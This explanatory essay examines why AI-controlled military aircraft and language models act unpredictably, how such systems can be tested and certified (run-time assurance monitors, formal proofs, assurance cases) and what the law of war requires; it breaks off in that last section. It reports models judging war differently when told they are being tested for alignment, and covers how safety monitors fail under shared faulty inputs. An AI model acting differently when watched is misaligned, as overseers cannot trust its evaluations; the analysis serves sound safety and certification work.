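The search aircraft flies 320 km in two hours. If its software chooses every 5 km whether to turn left, turn right or go straight, it makes 64 choices, which allow 3⁶⁴ routes, or about 3.4 × 10³⁰. Most of these are useless because they leave the box or cover the same ground twice, and route-planning software skips nearly all of them. But even ten choices allow 59,049 routes, and a person checking one per second would need more than 16 hours.

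The board game Go shows this problem clearly because both players see the whole board. Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ possible positions, according to Hassabis (2026), head of the company that built the Go program AlphaGo, in his retrospective *From games to biology and beyond*. AlphaGo used one neural network to suggest moves and another to estimate who would win. In March 2016 it played Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles. Its 37th move in the second game was so unconventional that professional commentators first took it for a mistake. About a hundred moves later, the stone was in exactly the position required for AlphaGo to win. Google DeepMind's page about the program, *AlphaGo*, puts the chance of such a move at 1 in 10,000.

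CNA (2017), an American defence research organisation, overstated the case when it took victories like this as evidence that AI is "fundamentally unpredictable". In the fourth game Lee played a move with the same 1 in 10,000 odds and won, so the same reasoning would make him fundamentally unpredictable too.

### Data the operator lacks

Both players in a game of Go have the same information, but the search aircraft's operator has only a map display. A data link that also carried the sensor readings would help if the operator had time to look at them and the enemy didn't jam the link.

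In April 2026 an AI agent flew the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses for research, with live infrared data instead of the simulated sensor inputs used in earlier tests. DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026) reports that it completed 27 intercepts of a T-38 jet over eight flights. An observer without the infrared feed could have been fairly confident that the aircraft would close on the T-38, but not which way it would turn next. The published results give the number of intercepts but not how well anyone predicted the turns.

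People can also mistake better information for better judgement. In August 2020 an AI agent beat an F-16 weapons instructor in simulated dogfights organised by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Aviation Today (2020) noted that the agent had perfect data on both aircraft, which never happens in combat.

### A difference of one millionth

Suppose the software is choosing between two valleys, 20 km ahead and 10 km apart, and scores the left one at 0.501 and the right one at 0.500. A little sensor noise could reverse the ranking, and eight minutes later the aircraft would be 10 km from where it would otherwise have been. The operator couldn't have predicted the choice but has little reason to mind, because the software rates the two valleys almost equally.

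Small differences matter more when they accumulate. *PHANG-MAN*, another agent from the 2020 contest, sent commands to a simulated F-16 fifty times a second, or up to 15,000 times in a five-minute fight. Its developers gave identical networks identical inputs on two types of graphics processor, and the outputs differed by about 0.000001. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) reports that this difference was sometimes enough to turn a win into a loss. The developers suspected that the processors rounded numbers differently. To address this, they trained the agent on data cut to six decimal places and cut its commands to two.

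Replaying a recorded search may produce a different route if the computer on the ground has a different processor.

### Tactics that nobody wrote

In reinforcement learning, engineers write a formula that rewards results, and the software adjusts itself over many trials to earn more reward. It learns a policy, a rule that turns each situation into an action. Engineers can't read the policy as they can the formula, because it consists of numbers inside a neural network. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* describes two of PHANG-MAN's policies that earned rewards for pointing at the opponent, whether or not they were behind it, and learned to attack from every side, including head on. A careful reader of the formula might have guessed that they would attack from every side, but not which turns they would make.

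Such policies have now flown an aircraft with pilots aboard. During 2025, students at the US Air Force Test Pilot School worked with Lockheed Martin to train agents to evade missiles, and that autumn they tested at least five of the agents against simulated missiles on about half a dozen flights in the X-62A. Aerospace America quotes a fighter pilot on the project who mostly saw the expected rolls and weaves but sometimes didn't recognise the technique. In one case, when the agent needed to go left, it banked right and pushed the nose away from the turn, which left the crew floating in their seats.

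Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) reports that the engineers could recreate the agents' flight behaviour in simulation afterwards, so other methods might have predicted a manoeuvre that surprised the crew. The manoeuvre's strangeness also does not show that it was better than a normal turn. The project tested whether skills learned in simulation would transfer to a real aircraft, and some of the missiles were impossible to evade.

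Other results that might settle the question are secret. The X-62A flew dogfights against crewed F-16s in 2023, but the programme manager declined to disclose who won, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. More flights are under way, and by July 2026 an AI agent was flying one of a group of converted F-16s in Florida, according to King (2026).

Learned tactics can also be familiar. In *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents*, Dantas, Maximo and Yoneyama (2026) trained simulated F-16s to fight two against two at long range. Nobody programmed the aircraft to cooperate, but the reward depended on the position of the whole team. Brazilian fighter pilots who watched recordings recognised mutual support and coordinated manoeuvres from their own training. The evidence is encouraging but limited, because the pilots judged by eye and the simulated aircraft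 stayed at one altitude.

In earlier informal tests, Dantas and colleagues rewarded each aircraft separately. The aircraft pursued conflicting goals and left the formation uncovered. Two search aircraft could fail in a similar way if each is rewarded for logging the first signal it finds. Both may race to the same valley, although a planner who studied either aircraft alone would have expected it to search its own half of the search box.

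### Two corridors and one missile battery

An enemy creates a harder problem, because a route becomes more dangerous if the enemy can predict it. Suppose the search aircraft can reach its box through a north or a south corridor, and the enemy has one missile battery, which can guard either corridor but not both. The table gives the aircraft's chance of survival.

| Aircraft's policy | Enemy guards north | Enemy guards south | Guaranteed chance |
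|---|---|---|---|
| Always north | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Always south | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Coin toss | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| North with probability 7/12 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 |

Always flying north looks like the cautious choice, but an enemy who notices the habit will guard north, and the aircraft will survive only 40% of the time. To find a better policy, let *p* be the probability of flying north. The chance of survival is then:

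if the enemy guards north: 0.4*p* + 0.9(1 − *p*) = 0.9 − 0.5*p*

if the enemy guards south: 0.9*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*) = 0.2 + 0.7*p*

Raising *p* lowers the first figure and raises the second, so the lower of the two is highest when they are equal. They are equal when 0.7 = 1.2*p*, so *p* = 7/12, and the chance of survival is then about 0.61 whichever corridor the enemy guards. The enemy can limit the aircraft's chance of survival to the same 0.61 by guarding north with probability 7/12, so no policy can guarantee more. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every game with two sides, finitely many choices and directly opposed interests has such a solution.

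The best policy here is to choose the corridor at random, with odds the planner knows exactly. Even a planner who wrote the software can do no better than guess north, which is right 58% of the time. Publishing the odds would not help the enemy, because the aircraft's chance of survival is the same whichever choice the enemy makes. But an enemy who always learned the result of the draw beforehand would cut that chance to about 0.32, which is lower than if the aircraft always flew north.

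The aircraft's own commander can still know the result. The planner could make the random draw before take-off and tell the operator which corridor to expect, and the aircraft would be just as safe as long as the enemy didn't find out. The game therefore gives a good reason to hide the route from the enemy, but not from the people in command.

Choosing at random is also best only against an enemy who can adapt. If the enemy guarded north 80% of the time out of habit, flying south every time would raise survival to 0.76. But if software learned this policy in training, survival would fall to 0.2 once the enemy moved the battery south. Dantas and colleagues acknowledge a similar risk for their agents, which trained against opponents that never adapted.

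### Does a foreseeable machine add anything?

These cases suggest a general reason to accept surprising decisions from machines. An operator who could foresee a machine's every move could give the same orders without it, so the machine wouldn't make the operator's decisions any better. A commander who wants better decisions than the staff can produce must therefore accept some that the staff didn't expect.

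A lot depends on whether "could foresee" means foresee in time, because an operator might need ten minutes to work out a turn that the aircraft has to make in two seconds. One operator could also foresee the routes of forty waypoint aircraft, since they are all in the plan, but could not fly all forty at once. Software flies a search leg as accurately in its eighteenth hour as in its first, which few pilots could do. Speed, numbers and endurance are all valuable even when the aircraft does nothing surprising.

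Companies that build air-combat agents often sell them on such grounds. Centaur, an AI agent from the German company Helsing, flew a Swedish Gripen E fighter on three test flights in May and June 2025. On the third, it manoeuvred against a crewed Gripen D at long range and told the Gripen E's pilot when to fire simulated missiles. TWZ's *Saab’s Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025) quotes a manager at Saab, the Gripen's manufacturer, as saying that the agent would free the pilot's "brain power" for other things. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) makes a similar case for the infrared trials. Neither company has published a measurement of how much attention its agent frees. An agent could free a pilot's attention even if the pilot could foresee all its moves.

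The argument is stronger for skill in the narrow sense, as move 37 shows, but even there it applies only to moves, not to the outcome. An amateur playing AlphaGo would have foreseen few of its moves but could still have been almost certain of losing. Similarly, the search aircraft's commander can foresee an on-time report far more easily than the route. The argument also doesn't require constant surprise. A missile-evasion agent that did what pilots expected 95% of the time could still add skill if its unexpected actions in the other 5% saved the aircraft.

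### The same crisis, asked five times

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, can also be unpredictable simply because they usually pick their words partly at random. This matters to armed forces that might ask them to recommend a course of action.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) put 9,514 prompts about nuclear policy to eight models, asking each model every prompt five times. In the escalation scenarios, a model had to recommend one of five options, from no escalation to the use of nuclear weapons. Models gave the same answer all five times on only 43% of these prompts, from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. On 24% of the escalation prompts, the same model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others.

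Some of this disagreement probably comes from the study's design, since the researchers set "temperature", which controls randomness in word choice, to 1 and shuffled the options each time. They also had no human answers for comparison, so a panel of experts might disagree just as often. The models were more consistent on whether a state should pursue nuclear weapons, with all five answers agreeing on 99% of prompts. Consistent answers were not necessarily restrained, since Gemini gave the steadiest answers on escalation but also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

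These mixed answers only superficially resemble the mixed policy in the corridor game. The game's 7/12 follows from the survival figures, so anyone can check it. Nobody derived the odds of a nuclear recommendation, and the scenarios have no agreed best answer.

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) compared people and models in simulated geopolitical crises. Both chose more severe actions in the second round than in the first. Qwen and Grok varied more across scenarios, while the human participants took a middle position.

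Wording can systematically change a model's answers. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to play a national leader and rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. He varied five facts, including the chance of success and the number of civilian victims, and collected 12,800 answers. Half of the prompts also included the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values". Average willingness was 7.3 in those prompts, compared with 20.7 in the rest. Without the sentence, the chance of success had the largest effect on 17 of the models, but with it, the number of civilian victims had the largest effect on 12.

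A military staff that tested a model with this sentence and then used the model without it would therefore misjudge both its answers and what drives them. But all 20 models became less willing to start the war, so somebody who knew about the effect could have predicted its direction. *The Prompt War* (2025), an earlier experiment on military intervention, found that high domestic support was one of the main influences on every model, even though the models differed widely in how willing they were to intervene on average.

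Past behaviour was a less reliable guide when models played against each other. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 simulated nuclear crises between three models, in which each side had to forecast the other's next action before both moved at once. He scored actions on a scale that reached 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. In games without a deadline, the forecasts missed by an average of 85 to 149 points, depending on the model. GPT-5.2 was restrained in these games, where the median of its highest score in each game was 175, but that median was 900 in games with a deadline.

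GPT-5.2's opponents were slow to adjust. On the last turn of one game, Gemini predicted a conventional attack, citing GPT-5.2's habit of doing less than it threatened. GPT-5.2 instead chose a large nuclear campaign, which the game's random accident rule then escalated to all-out nuclear war. Payne can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from the effect of the scenarios that included them. Still, the case shows how a forecast based on an opponent's past behavior can be reasonable but badly wrong once the opponent has a reason to act differently.

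### Surprising and poor

A course of action that is optimal by a badly chosen measure, or in an inaccurate model of the world, can surprise everyone and be bad.

Some surprises happen because people leave a rule out of the measure they use to judge a system's actions. The AI agents in DARPA's air-combat programme won all five of their simulated dogfights against human pilots, but the contest omitted part of a pilot's job. Defense News (2024) reported that the agents had not yet learned to follow safety guidelines, including those that keep a pilot from breaking the jet. A pilot trained on those guidelines might never consider a manoeuvre that violates them, and so might not predict it.

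An operator who sees the search aircraft turn unexpectedly can't tell from the surprise alone whether the software has found a better route or is pursuing the wrong thing. The commentators on move 37 had the same difficulty, even though they were experts and could see the whole board.

A wrong model of the world is harder to notice, because the software may perform perfectly in a simulation that contains the same error. DARPA (2023) reported no major problems when AI agents first flew the X-62A, but there were some differences from the simulated results. The programme manager said this was to be expected.

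In the corridor game, a single wrong number can lower the aircraft's chance of survival. Suppose the enemy has bought better missiles, so the chance of surviving a guarded north corridor is 0.1, but the planner still believes it is 0.4. The software keeps choosing north with probability 7/12, so its choice is as hard to predict as before. The enemy, who knows about the missiles, guards north every time, and the aircraft's chance of survival drops to 0.43. With the right number, the software would have chosen north with probability 7/15 and guaranteed a 0.53 chance of survival.

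## How can a system with unpredictable actions be tested and certified?

An authority can certify the search aircraft without predicting its route if it can specify what the aircraft must never do and collect evidence that the aircraft won't do it. For example, it can require the aircraft to stay inside the box, keep above a minimum height and land where it should. Such limits are much easier to test than the quality of the software's decisions, but a certificate that covers only the limits gives no assurance that the aircraft will find a radar.

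### What conventional certification assumes

Most airliner software has to satisfy DO-178C, a standard that the US aviation body RTCA published in 2011. It sets five levels of rigour, from Level A for software whose failure could cause a crash to Level E for software with no effect on safety. Developers write high-level requirements for what the software must do, derive low-level requirements for how it will do it, and then write the code. They must trace each piece of code to a requirement and each requirement to a test that the software passes.

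The waypoint aircraft suits this process. If it must turn onto the fourth leg at the end of the third, an inspector can find the code that makes the turn, test it and get the same result every time.

DO-178C concerns whether software meets its requirements, not whether anyone can foresee an aircraft's route, so a hand-written route planner could pass even if its turns surprised everybody. The hard part is writing the requirements. A requirement such as "Choose the route with the best chance of finding the radar before the deadline" gives a tester nothing to compare a particular turn with. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists incomplete, poorly defined and untestable requirements among the main difficulties in testing autonomous systems.

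Testers can partly get around this by comparing programs. In differential testing, one of the methods in the US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), they run similar programs on the same inputs and treat any disagreement as a possible fault. If two route planners receive the same signals and only one turns toward the valley, an engineer should find out why. The disagreement alone doesn't show which planner is wrong.

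Machine learning also makes it impossible to trace each part of the software to a requirement. People design conventional software for other people to read, and each part of the code serves a stated function. In a trained network, the machine produces the low-level design, and nobody can match a particular number inside it to a requirement. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a draft standard for aircraft, is meant to address this problem. It comes from SAE International and EUROCAE, a European body that writes standards for aviation equipment.

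Testers may also be unable to repeat a test exactly. Wind and signals are never the same on two live flights, and one early turn changes everything the sensors register afterwards. The US Department of Defense warns its testers that repeated training on the same data can produce different models. Approval of one trained network therefore doesn't carry over to another, even if the same engineers trained it in the same way.

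Military airworthiness codes borrow many of these civil assumptions. The 2009 edition of STANAG 4671, NATO's code for large fixed-wing drones, excluded flights whose profile wasn't set in advance or in which the crew couldn't predict the drone's actions. In 2020 NATO added "potentially unpredictable" to its definition of "autonomous", so the 2009 edition didn't cover the aircraft that best fitted the new definition.

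### What a clean test record can support

Testers could simply fly the aircraft many times and count the failures. Suppose it leaves the box with probability *p* on each flight, and what happens on one flight doesn't affect the next. The chance of *n* flights without a failure is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians often set this chance to 5%:

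(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

This value of *p* is called the 95% upper bound. After 3,000 flights without a failure, the bound is 1 in 1,000, because a higher true failure rate would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, or 1 in 630 for 3,000 flights. The search aircraft that succeeded in 999 of its 1,000 farmland trials could therefore have a true failure rate as high as 1 in 211.

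Airworthiness authorities may want the worst accidents to happen less than once per million flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would take about three million flight hours without such an accident. A hundred aircraft, each flying six hours a day, would need almost 14 years to complete them.

Published flight tests of AI fall far short of these numbers. DARPA reported in 2024 that the X-62A had made 21 flights in its air-combat programme between December 2022 and September 2023. Even 21 flights of a single system without a failure would only put an upper bound of roughly 1 in 7 on its failure rate. But engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during those flights, so the flights did not all test the same system.

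The 3/*n* rule also assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose testers fly over the same 30 arrangements of terrain and radars 100 times each, and the software nearly always behaves the same way in the same arrangement. The 3,000 flights then test only about 30 cases, so the bound is around 10% instead of 0.1%. If all 30 arrangements are on farmland, the trials provide no bound on the failure rate in mountains.

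Simulation makes large numbers of test hours practical. A hundred computers, each running at 100 times normal speed, could simulate three million flight hours in 12.5 days, including conditions too rare or dangerous for live tests. But these hours provide evidence only about failures the simulator can reproduce. If the simulated radio link never drops out behind a mountain, three million hours without a failure provide no evidence about lost links. Engineers therefore need live flights to check the simulator. They might fly a few hundred searches, repeat them in simulation with the recorded wind and signals, and look for differences.

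Testers can also use simulation to look for failures. If ten conditions, such as wind and the number of decoys, have four settings each, there are more than a million combinations, but a few dozen well-chosen tests can cover every pair of settings. These tests can catch a fault that appears when two conditions coincide but may miss one that needs three. They also can't show how often the system would fail in real missions, because the testers chose the cases instead of drawing them at random from those missions. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) considers exhaustive testing infeasible for AI whose behaviour varies with its inputs and surroundings, and puts more weight on testing how well the AI handles changed conditions.

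Changing the software also weakens the evidence. The 3,000 flights tested the old version, so after an update engineers must argue that the change could not have affected the behaviour they tested. If the aircraft adjusts itself after every mission, each version flies only once. Earlier flights may still be informative if the adjustments are small, but the 3/*n* rule no longer applies.

### Limits and the monitor that enforces them

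The UK Ministry of Defence's directive on military AI, *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), accepts that a reliable system need not be entirely predictable, but its behaviour has to meet the intended outcomes within acceptable performance criteria. The directive also requires measures that constrain the system, which may limit its area, time or functions. The search aircraft already has a set area and a deadline, and a limit on its functions might let it report radars but not jam them.

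A design called run-time assurance enforces such limits in flight. It combines a complex controller, a monitor, a switching rule and a simple fallback. In the search aircraft, the complex controller is the route planner. Ten times a second, the monitor uses the aircraft's position, speed and heading to calculate whether a banked turn toward the middle of the box, started now, would keep the aircraft inside. When it is almost too late for that turn to work, the switching rule gives control to the fallback, which makes the turn. The route planner can resume once the aircraft is well inside the box again.

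The margin reduces the area the aircraft can search. The aircraft needs 350 m to turn, a two-second delay adds 90 m, a 30 km/h tailwind adds about 100 m, and the engineers might allow 60 m for errors in the estimated position. If the monitor always acts 600 m from the edge, the aircraft can't search about 6% of the box. A more sophisticated monitor could let the aircraft fly closer when it is travelling parallel to the edge, but would be harder to verify.

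The monitor and the fallback can be short, fixed programs, which suit a conventional standard such as DO-178C. Engineers can also test them without waiting for the route planner to make a mistake. In simulation, they could steer the aircraft toward the boundary 3,000 times, from different directions and in different winds. If the monitor stops the aircraft every time, the bound on the monitor's miss rate is 1 in 1,000.

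Suppose another 3,000 clean trials have shown that the route planner plots a route out of the box on fewer than 1 flight in 1,000. If the monitor misses at most 1 in 1,000 of those routes, the aircraft leaves the box on at most 1 flight in a million. The engineers have supported this figure with 6,000 trials instead of three million, although with somewhat less than 95% confidence.

Multiplying the failure rates is valid only if the planner and the monitor fail independently. Suppose that on 1 flight in 10,000, enemy jamming shifts the estimated position by several kilometres. If both programs use this estimate, the aircraft can leave the box while both calculate that it is still inside. The true failure rate is then about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the calculated rate. Giving the monitor its own source of position, such as bearings on ground beacons, would reduce the problem.

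The monitor can also take over when there is no danger. A false alarm at the edge of the box wastes about a minute, but an unnecessary turn near a mountain or another aircraft could cause a collision. Engineers therefore have to show that the fallback is safe wherever the monitor might trigger it.

Run-time assurance works only for limits that the monitor can measure. For example, the monitor can enforce a minimum height, but it can't stop the aircraft from mistaking a decoy for a radar. That would require a simple and reliable test for decoys, and if engineers had one, they would put it in the search software itself.

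### Ground-collision avoidance on the F-16

The US Air Force has used this design in F-16s since 2014, with human pilots as the unpredictable controllers. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. It waits until recovery is barely possible, then rolls the wings level, pulls up at about five times the force of gravity and returns control to the pilot. It has saved at least ten pilots, including a student who lost consciousness during a hard turn over Arizona in 2016 and whose aircraft dived toward the ground.

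The system's designers ranked doing no harm first, staying out of the pilot's way second, and preventing collisions third. They therefore accepted that the system would miss some crashes in exchange for fewer false alarms, because false alarms could have led pilots to switch it off. It does not protect against collisions with other aircraft, and it depends on accurate terrain and position data. The number of pilots saved is good evidence that the system works, but calculating its miss rate also requires the number of crashes it failed to prevent.

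The X-62A uses a similar arrangement for AI agents. Automatic safety trips disconnect the experimental software when the aircraft nears set limits, and pilots aboard can switch it off. DARPA reported that the pilots never had to switch it off during the 2023 dogfights. These protections made it reasonable to fly agents with a short test record. An uncrewed aircraft needs a fallback that doesn't depend on a pilot aboard.

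### Proofs about small networks

Tests can only sample a system's possible inputs, whereas formal verification uses mathematics to cover all of them. Suppose a tiny network receives a signal's strength *x* and closeness *y*, each between 0 and 1, and commands this bank angle, in degrees:

bank = 20 × max(0, 0.5*x* + 0.3*y*)

No test is needed to show that the bank angle can't exceed 16 degrees, whatever the sensors register, because the sum 0.5*x* + 0.3*y* can't exceed 0.8.

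Practical networks contain many such units. Each is "on" when its sum is positive and "off" otherwise, so 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ possible on-off patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. A verification program has to rule out huge groups of patterns at once. In 2017, a Stanford-led team did this with 300-unit networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for drones. It proved some of the properties it checked and found inputs that violated others. Later tools can handle larger networks, but in the worst case the work still grows exponentially with the number of units.

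A proof also covers only the network, not the sensors that supply its inputs. In the example, the bank stays below 16 degrees even if the "signal" comes from a decoy. Rounding on the real processor can also invalidate a proof that assumes exact arithmetic. Tiny rounding differences sometimes turned PHANG-MAN's wins into losses.

### Freezing the software and releasing it in stages

Engineers can stop the software from learning before they release it, so that it doesn't change after they test it. The aircraft then only records data. Every three months, say, engineers retrain the software on the ground, test the new version and install it across the fleet. The UK Ministry of Defence requires tests of both new and existing behaviour after such an update, because retraining can make a network lose earlier skills, a problem called "catastrophic forgetting". For example, a network retrained to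 ignore a new decoy might no longer recognise an old radar.

Enemy tactics can change after a system's software is frozen. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* warns that a system that tested well can fail six months into operational use as data and adversaries change. A search aircraft with frozen software would keep mistaking the same new decoy for a real target until the next release. One that learned in service might adapt sooner, but it might also learn to perform worse. Freezing seems the better choice for a function that could kill people if it went wrong, because engineers know that the version in use is the one they tested.

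They can also expand the aircraft's use in stages. An air force might begin with 300 flights over empty sea, where a crash would probably hurt nobody. If none fails, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1%, which might justify flights over thinly populated farmland. Another 3,000 flights there without a failure might justify flights near towns. This limits the harm while the evidence is weak, but evidence from one stage only partly applies to the next. For instance, a town has far more transmitters than the sea, and the software may react to them.

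After a system is released, failures may be too rare to reveal a problem quickly. If a new enemy tactic raised the failure rate from 1 in 1,000 flights to 1 in 100, the fleet would have to make about 300 flights to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure. Counting how often the run-time monitor takes over would reveal the problem sooner. If takeovers normally occur on 2% of flights and rise to 10%, 50 flights will produce about five takeovers instead of one. The US Department of Defense requires its testers to help detect shifts in the data that a system receives, and to support ways of returning a fielded system to an earlier version or a safer mode.

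### Putting the evidence into one argument

An assurance case is a structured argument that connects a claim about a system to the evidence for it. For the search aircraft, the main claim might be that it leaves its box less than once in a million flights over farmland. This depends on smaller claims: the monitor detects the boundary in time, the fallback turn works in strong winds, the position estimate is accurate, and the farmland resembles the test area. Engineers attach tests, proofs and flight records to each claim. If a reviewer then learns about the enemy's jamming, they can use this structure to see more easily that the claim about position has failed and that the claim about the monitor depends on it.

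The argument can be persuasive but still wrong. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), which reports discussions with people involved in certification, found that it is difficult to set objective criteria that would lead different auditors to the same result. Auditors also need expertise in both safety and data science, and suppliers may want to hide parts of the argument to protect their intellectual property.

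A safety case, which is this kind of argument applied to safety, can miss key dangers. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and had missed the key dangers, partly because many of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway.

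### What current official documents cover

The US manual governs operational tests, in which the forces try out a system under realistic conditions. Independent testers must keep a set of test data that the developers never see, including examples unlike those in the training data. They also assess how well users can predict and interpret the system's actions, and whether users recognise unexpected behaviour and react to it. The manual also covers what happens when a system leaves its expected performance range. It treats predictability as something to measure but sets no general pass mark, so testers could report that operators correctly predicted only one route in eight without failing the aircraft.

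The US Department of Defense guidebook for earlier, developmental tests recommends run-time assurance, assurance cases and certification task by task. It covers AI built from "complex programming rules" as well as machine learning, but not automatic systems without such rules. It therefore applies to the search aircraft but not to the waypoint aircraft. Whether it applies to a waypoint aircraft with fifty extra rules is arguable.

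JSP 936 allows an argument by comparison. If software takes over route planning from people, the risk of failure should be no greater than when people did the planning. This is a fair standard, but applying it requires data on how often human planners fail. If they sent an aircraft outside its permitted area once in 10,000 flights, testers would need about 30,000 clean flights to show that the software was no worse. JSP 936 also forbids the use of AI where too much risk remains after the assurance process. Its cover note acknowledges that the directive describes an "aiming point or ideal end state", since many of the supporting tools are still in development. Performance monitoring is compulsory, but CSIS finds that contracts do not yet include concrete terms for it.

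The ministry also tells its programmes to adopt civil standards where possible, so civil work on machine learning matters to military buyers. SAE International and EUROCAE have repeatedly delayed their machine-learning standard, ARP6983/ED-324. A first ballot in 2025 drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group's page, still lists the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. The first edition will go no higher than Level C, which covers functions whose failure could injure people or make the aircraft harder to fly safely but should not cause a crash.

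The table applies the documents to two learned parts that the search aircraft might have: a signal recogniser trained on labelled recordings and a route policy trained through reinforcement learning.

| Document | Status | Signal recogniser | Learned route policy | Learning in service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US manual | In effect since December 2024 | Covered | Excluded until test procedures mature | Testers must describe how behaviour changes as the system learns |
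| JSP 936 | Issued in November 2024, with reviews at least every two years | Covered | Covered | Allowed if plans set out how to control and assure it |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Draft | Covered up to Level C | Excluded; a study of the gaps is due in June 2027 | Excluded |

The exclusions matter because reinforcement learning can produce surprising tactics like those already seen in air-combat tests. JSP 936 covers reinforcement learning, but it mostly sets goals for evidence rather than prescribing particular tests.

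Europe's civil aviation regulator, EASA, is moving to cover more types and uses of AI. EASA (2026) distinguishes AI that informs people, AI that assists them, AI that acts under their oversight and AI that operates with little or no real-time intervention. It proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025, and Unmanned Airspace reported that a second proposal would apply them to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA published draft guidance that adds reinforcement learning and operations with no human user present, and took comments until August. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) points out that EASA sets objectives but that no regulatory guidelines yet cover the tools and methods developers would use to meet them.

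NATO has no counterpart as specific as these. Its Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board began work on a certification standard for responsible AI in 2023 and was still developing it when the British ministry issued JSP 936 in November 2024. A common standard could let one ally rely on another's tests, but only for the same version of the aircraft under similar conditions.

### Who accepts the remaining risk

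Testing never reduces the risk to zero, so someone must decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. In the British forces, that person is a duty holder, a named commander or senior official who is responsible for risks to life from an activity. This arrangement grew out of Haddon-Cave's review. Spayne, Lacey and colleagues explain in *Autonomy is the answer, what was the question again?* that Royal Navy duty holders must keep risks "as low as reasonably practicable", and that more serious risks go to more senior people. In an emergency, a commanding officer may deliberately exceed the approved risk but is then accountable for the decision.

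Suppose the search aircraft has no run-time monitor, and 3,000 clean flights support a rate of fewer than 1 departure from the box in 1,000 flights. If the fleet makes 500 flights a year beside a town, there could still be close to one departure every two years. The duty holder could accept that risk, require a monitor, or keep the aircraft away from the town. A lawyer's weapons review and a minister's policy approval would be separate decisions.

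Duty holders usually rely on two kinds of assurance. Equipment authorities show that a machine is "safe to operate", while training authorities and commanding officers make sure that people "operate safely". Spayne and colleagues compare these to a car's roadworthiness certificate and a driver's licence. They argue that autonomous systems fall between the two, because the machine makes some decisions that an operator would otherwise make, and training authorities have no expertise in checking the data used to train it. They propose a third category, "safe to operate itself safely", in which data scientists would examine the training data and the resulting behaviour. When they published the proposal, they were still testing it in interviews with duty holders, engineers and others.

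A third category may be unnecessary for the search aircraft's route. If a verified monitor keeps the aircraft inside its limits, safety depends mostly on the monitor, which an equipment authority can assess like any other device. The case for a third category is stronger when safety depends on learned judgement. For example, if an armed version had to tell a radar from a clinic's communications mast, no simple fallback could correct a mistake it made with high confidence.

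JSP 936 adds officials to this chain. Each of the UK Ministry of Defence's main organisations must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, and when a system passes from development into use, the officer in the receiving organisation must understand and accept the risk. The ministry sends AI projects with critical ethical risks to one of its most senior civil servants or, exceptionally, to ministers, while organisations can approve projects with minor risks themselves. It also holds that responsibility doesn't rest only with the operator or duty holder, because someone must answer for things such as the quality of the training data. The US guidebook similarly warns that autonomy shifts safety responsibilities from the user to the designer, developer and tester. Spreading responsibility reflects who shapes the system, but it could leave a duty holder taking responsibility for work that nobody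 in the chain of command can check.

The people approving a system also need to know what kind of system it is. Spayne and colleagues interviewed 20 people from the ministry and industry, and most confused automated capabilities with autonomous ones, even though they knew systems such as the Phalanx gun in detail. The researchers expect that some autonomous systems will never qualify for certification, and they advise developers to ask whether a task needs autonomy at all. For example, if the radar is known to transmit all day from one of a few hilltops, the waypoint aircraft could probably find it, and the duty holder would have to accept much less on trust.

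## What does the law of war require to be predictable?

The law of war requires people to foresee the harm from an attack well enough to limit it, but not to foresee which route an armed search aircraft will take. The most important rules are three articles of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and mainly covers wars between states. None contains the word "predictable". Diplomats at the UN have repeatedly considered including the word in a new text on autonomous weapons, but they haven't reached agreement yet.

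Suppose a commander orders the armed search aircraft to attack any air-defence radar it finds in the box. The operator can abort an attack only while the radio link is working. The box contains a village and, some distance away, a clinic with a communications mast.

### Three articles, one armed aircraft

Article 36 requires a state to conduct a legal review when it studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, so it applies long before the flight. Lawyers usually judge the weapon by its normal, expected use, not by every possible misuse. They therefore need to know how the aircraft will affect people and objects in the places where the armed forces plan to use it. Which valley it searches first matters little to them unless the order changes those effects. For instance, an aircraft that left the village until last might run out of fuel and crash there.

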